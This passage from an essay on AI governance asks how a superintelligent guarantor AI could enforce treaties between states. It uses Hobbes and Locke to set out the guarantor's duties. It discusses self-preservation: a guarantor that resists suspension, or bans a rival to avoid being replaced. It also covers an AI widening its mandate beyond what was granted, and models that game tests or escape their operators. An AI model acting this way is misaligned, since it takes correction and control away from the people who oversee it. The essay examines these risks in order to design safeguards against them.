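The model partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, since it describes conditions under which a powerful AI would spare people for its own benefit. It is a weaker answer to the claim about promises. In the model, an AI that rules alone never trades, because taxing is always more profitable. Thompson suggests that such an AI might accept a fixed limit on its taxes so that people would invest more. It would have reason to respect that limit only while that was profitable.

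If a self-interested guarantor of this kind taxed A and B's 10,000 units at 30%, they would have 7,000 left to share. It would enforce their agreement only where doing so increased its own income. They might still prefer this to a war, but they set out to build a guarantor that takes no share.

### A thousand copies and a successor

When a weaker AI makes a promise, a guarantor's strength can't settle who the parties are. Suppose D runs a thousand copies of a model, and one copy agrees to do a month of honest safety research in return for 10 units of computing time. A week later D retrains the model, and a week after that D replaces it with a new one. The guarantor has to know which of these systems owes the work and who gets the 10 units.

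| Who or what owes the duty | The other copies | After retraining | After replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance that agreed | Owe nothing | Duty ends | Duty ends |
| The weights | Owe it too | Duty ends, if any change makes a new party | Duty ends |
| The lineage | Owe it too | Duty continues | Duty continues if the new model counts as a descendant |
| The operator | D must make them comply | Duty continues | Duty continues |

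An instance is a single running copy, which may exist only for one conversation. It can trade what it can deliver at once, but it will usually stop running before it can keep a promise about next year. Transformer notes that a deal with one instance may not bind the others. D could exploit this by having one copy sign a ban on weapons research while the other 999 do the research.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine most of how it behaves. Identical copies have the same weights, and a guarantor can check a file of weights against a digital fingerprint. But D could change a few numbers and produce a file with a different fingerprint while barely changing the model's behaviour. If each new file counted as a new party, D could quickly end any promise this way.

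*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, a right as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. It leaves open how to count AIs that can copy themselves. Under this proposal, the guarantor could not confiscate the weights of an AI that broke an agreement, so the AI would need other property that could be confiscated. D would also need compensation for a model it had paid to build.

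A lineage is a line of models in which each one develops from or replaces the last. It survives retraining, much as a state survives a change of government. But a lineage can be hard to trace. D's next model might be trained from scratch and share only its name, training data and makers with the old one. A stranger might download the old model and adapt it, or train a different one on its answers. If the duty passed to every descendant, it would extend to people who had never heard of the agreement.

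Yudkowsky and Soares think a weaker AI may sincerely promise something that its smarter successor rejects, and they note that few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. A successor with very different aims is in some ways like a new state that inherits a treaty, except that D chose the successor's aims. If D could end a promise by training a model to reject it, the promise would be worthless to everyone else.

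The operator, D, is the easiest to hold responsible because it has money and a legal identity, and it decides which copies run and what replaces them. For almost every promise today, the guarantor should treat D as the party and require it to make all its models comply. This fails mainly when D loses control of a model, because a thief has copied the weights or the model has escaped. Serious bans should therefore also attach to the model itself, as the 1977 treaty's duties attached to the Danube. Anyone who obtains or adapts the weights would have to obey the weapons ban but would not owe D's payments.

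If the law ever lets AIs be parties, each lineage should have one account that all its copies share. Otherwise a thousand copies could each claim the 10 units, and D could multiply its models' income by running more of them. A successor could either take over the account with its debts or decline both. Copies should share any voting rights in the same way. AI Frontiers warns that one company could otherwise create an enormous number of voters.

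### Does the guarantor owe anyone anything?

None of these rules covers the guarantor. A and B could make it a party to their agreement, with a duty to enforce the terms impartially, but they would have no way to hold it to that duty. Political philosophers have long debated the same problem with kings.

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that the sovereign is not a party to the agreement that creates it. People agree with each other to give up the right to govern themselves. The sovereign promises them nothing, so it cannot break the agreement. Hobbes thought people could not contract as a single body with the sovereign, because they are not one until they have a sovereign. If each person made a separate contract with it, nobody could judge a claim that it had broken one, and people would be back to settling disputes by fighting.

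Only part of this applies to a guarantor. A and B are already organised states before they build it, so they could contract with it as soon as it was running. But Hobbes's point about the missing judge applies fully. Any court strong enough to overrule the guarantor would be the real guarantor, and we would then have to ask who could overrule the court.

John Locke rejected the idea of a ruler who owes his subjects nothing. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), he compared people who submit to an absolute ruler because they fear each other to people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. Locke argued that government has only a "fiduciary power", entrusted to it for certain ends. If it acts against those ends, it forfeits the power and the people may place it elsewhere.

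A trustee can owe strict duties without having made a bargain with the people it serves. On Locke's view, the guarantor would hold its weapons and computers only to enforce the agreement. It could not keep a share of the resources, and it would have to explain its decisions to A and B. On Hobbes's view, it would owe them none of this. But he thought subjects stop owing obedience to a sovereign that can no longer protect them, so A and B would be free to defend themselves if the guarantor stopped working.

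Locke gives a much better account than Hobbes of the duties a guarantor should have, and A and B never meant to give it the general authority of Hobbes's sovereign. But Locke's remedy for a broken trust was revolution. Rebels could defeat a king because his power depended on soldiers and tax collectors, who might desert him. Nobody could defeat a guarantor that met its specification, so its duties would be valid but unenforceable unless the founders built a way to enforce them into it.

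The guarantor might be designed to stop unless A and B both renewed its authority every year. Either state could then escape its promises by refusing to renew. If the guarantor stopped only when both refused, it could keep its authority by favouring one of them. A third option is to let either state call for a review by an independent panel with the power to suspend the guarantor. A short list of emergency bans would stay in force during the suspension under some simpler system. Every version relies on the guarantor not resisting its own suspension, which again depends on how people built it.

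### Judging its own case

Disputes in which the guarantor has an interest are likely to be common. Suppose D develops a new system that could do the guarantor's job at half the cost, and the guarantor has to decide whether that system is a banned weapon. If it decides that the system is banned, it also protects itself from being replaced, and A and B may not be able to tell whether this influenced its decision.

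Kolt describes this problem for AI systems in general. They will be subjects of law when their actions comply with it or break it, and users of law when they make contracts or go to court. Increasingly they will also write, interpret and enforce it. A system that does all of this could write its own rules. It might, for example, relax the regulation of cryptocurrency to make its own transactions easier. Kolt notes that several Claude models, at Anthropic's invitation, helped draft the document that guides Claude's behaviour.

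Kolt also asks why an AI would obey the law at all, and compares two traditions in legal philosophy. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin defined a law as a sovereign's command backed by a threat of punishment. That doesn't explain why the guarantor should obey, since nobody can threaten it. H. L. A. Hart thought that people in a working legal system take an "internal point of view", using rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct. A guarantor would need something similar. Kolt calls it an open question whether researchers can build this into an AI, because AI systems tend to find shortcuts through tests of their behaviour and often act differently when they recognise a test.

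Hobbes allowed a subject to sue the sovereign over debt or land, but only before judges the sovereign appointed, and not if the sovereign claimed the property by right of its power. Locke thought that nobody should judge their own case and that the people must decide whether a ruler has broken their trust. The founders should follow Locke and send any dispute about the guarantor's powers, budget or replacement to a separate tribunal. If the tribunal uses AI, it should use a model from a different developer. Kolt warns that systems built on the same underlying model will share its biases, so a second copy of the guarantor would offer little independent judgement.

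The tribunal also needs time to hear a case. Kolt worries that perfect enforcement would leave no room for civil disobedience, and might punish people before they could challenge a rule in court. If A thinks the guarantor has misread the resource terms, A should be able to place the disputed payment in trust until the tribunal rules. Enforcement of the weapons ban can't wait in the same way, but the guarantor can stop a suspected project without destroying it.

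### Changing the mandate

A and B will probably want to change the guarantor's instructions at some point, if only because they failed to foresee something. Hobbes said that subjects may not change their form of government without the sovereign's permission. A guarantor whose permission was required could veto any limit on its own power. Under Locke's theory, the power belongs to those who granted it. So if A and B both want to narrow the mandate or end it, the guarantor should comply, even if it predicts that they will regret it. It may tell them why it disagrees, but a superintelligence arguing to keep its role could be very persuasive, so the tribunal should also hear other advice.

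The guarantor must not extend its own mandate. Locke thought a legislature could not hand over its power, because the people had given it the power only to make laws, not to make legislators. A guarantor should likewise have no authority to appoint its successor or take on new tasks. It could still expand its role through interpretation, for example by gradually treating more kinds of research as banned weapons. Publishing each interpretation in language that people can follow would help expose this, and either state should be able to appeal an interpretation to the tribunal.

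A and B together should not have unlimited power over the mandate either. They might agree to use the guarantor against country C and divide C's territory between them, and a guarantor limited only by their joint consent would do it. A and B's agreement should be enough to end or reduce the mandate, since this leaves the guarantor with less power over everyone. Extending it should also require the consent of those over whom the guarantor would gain power.
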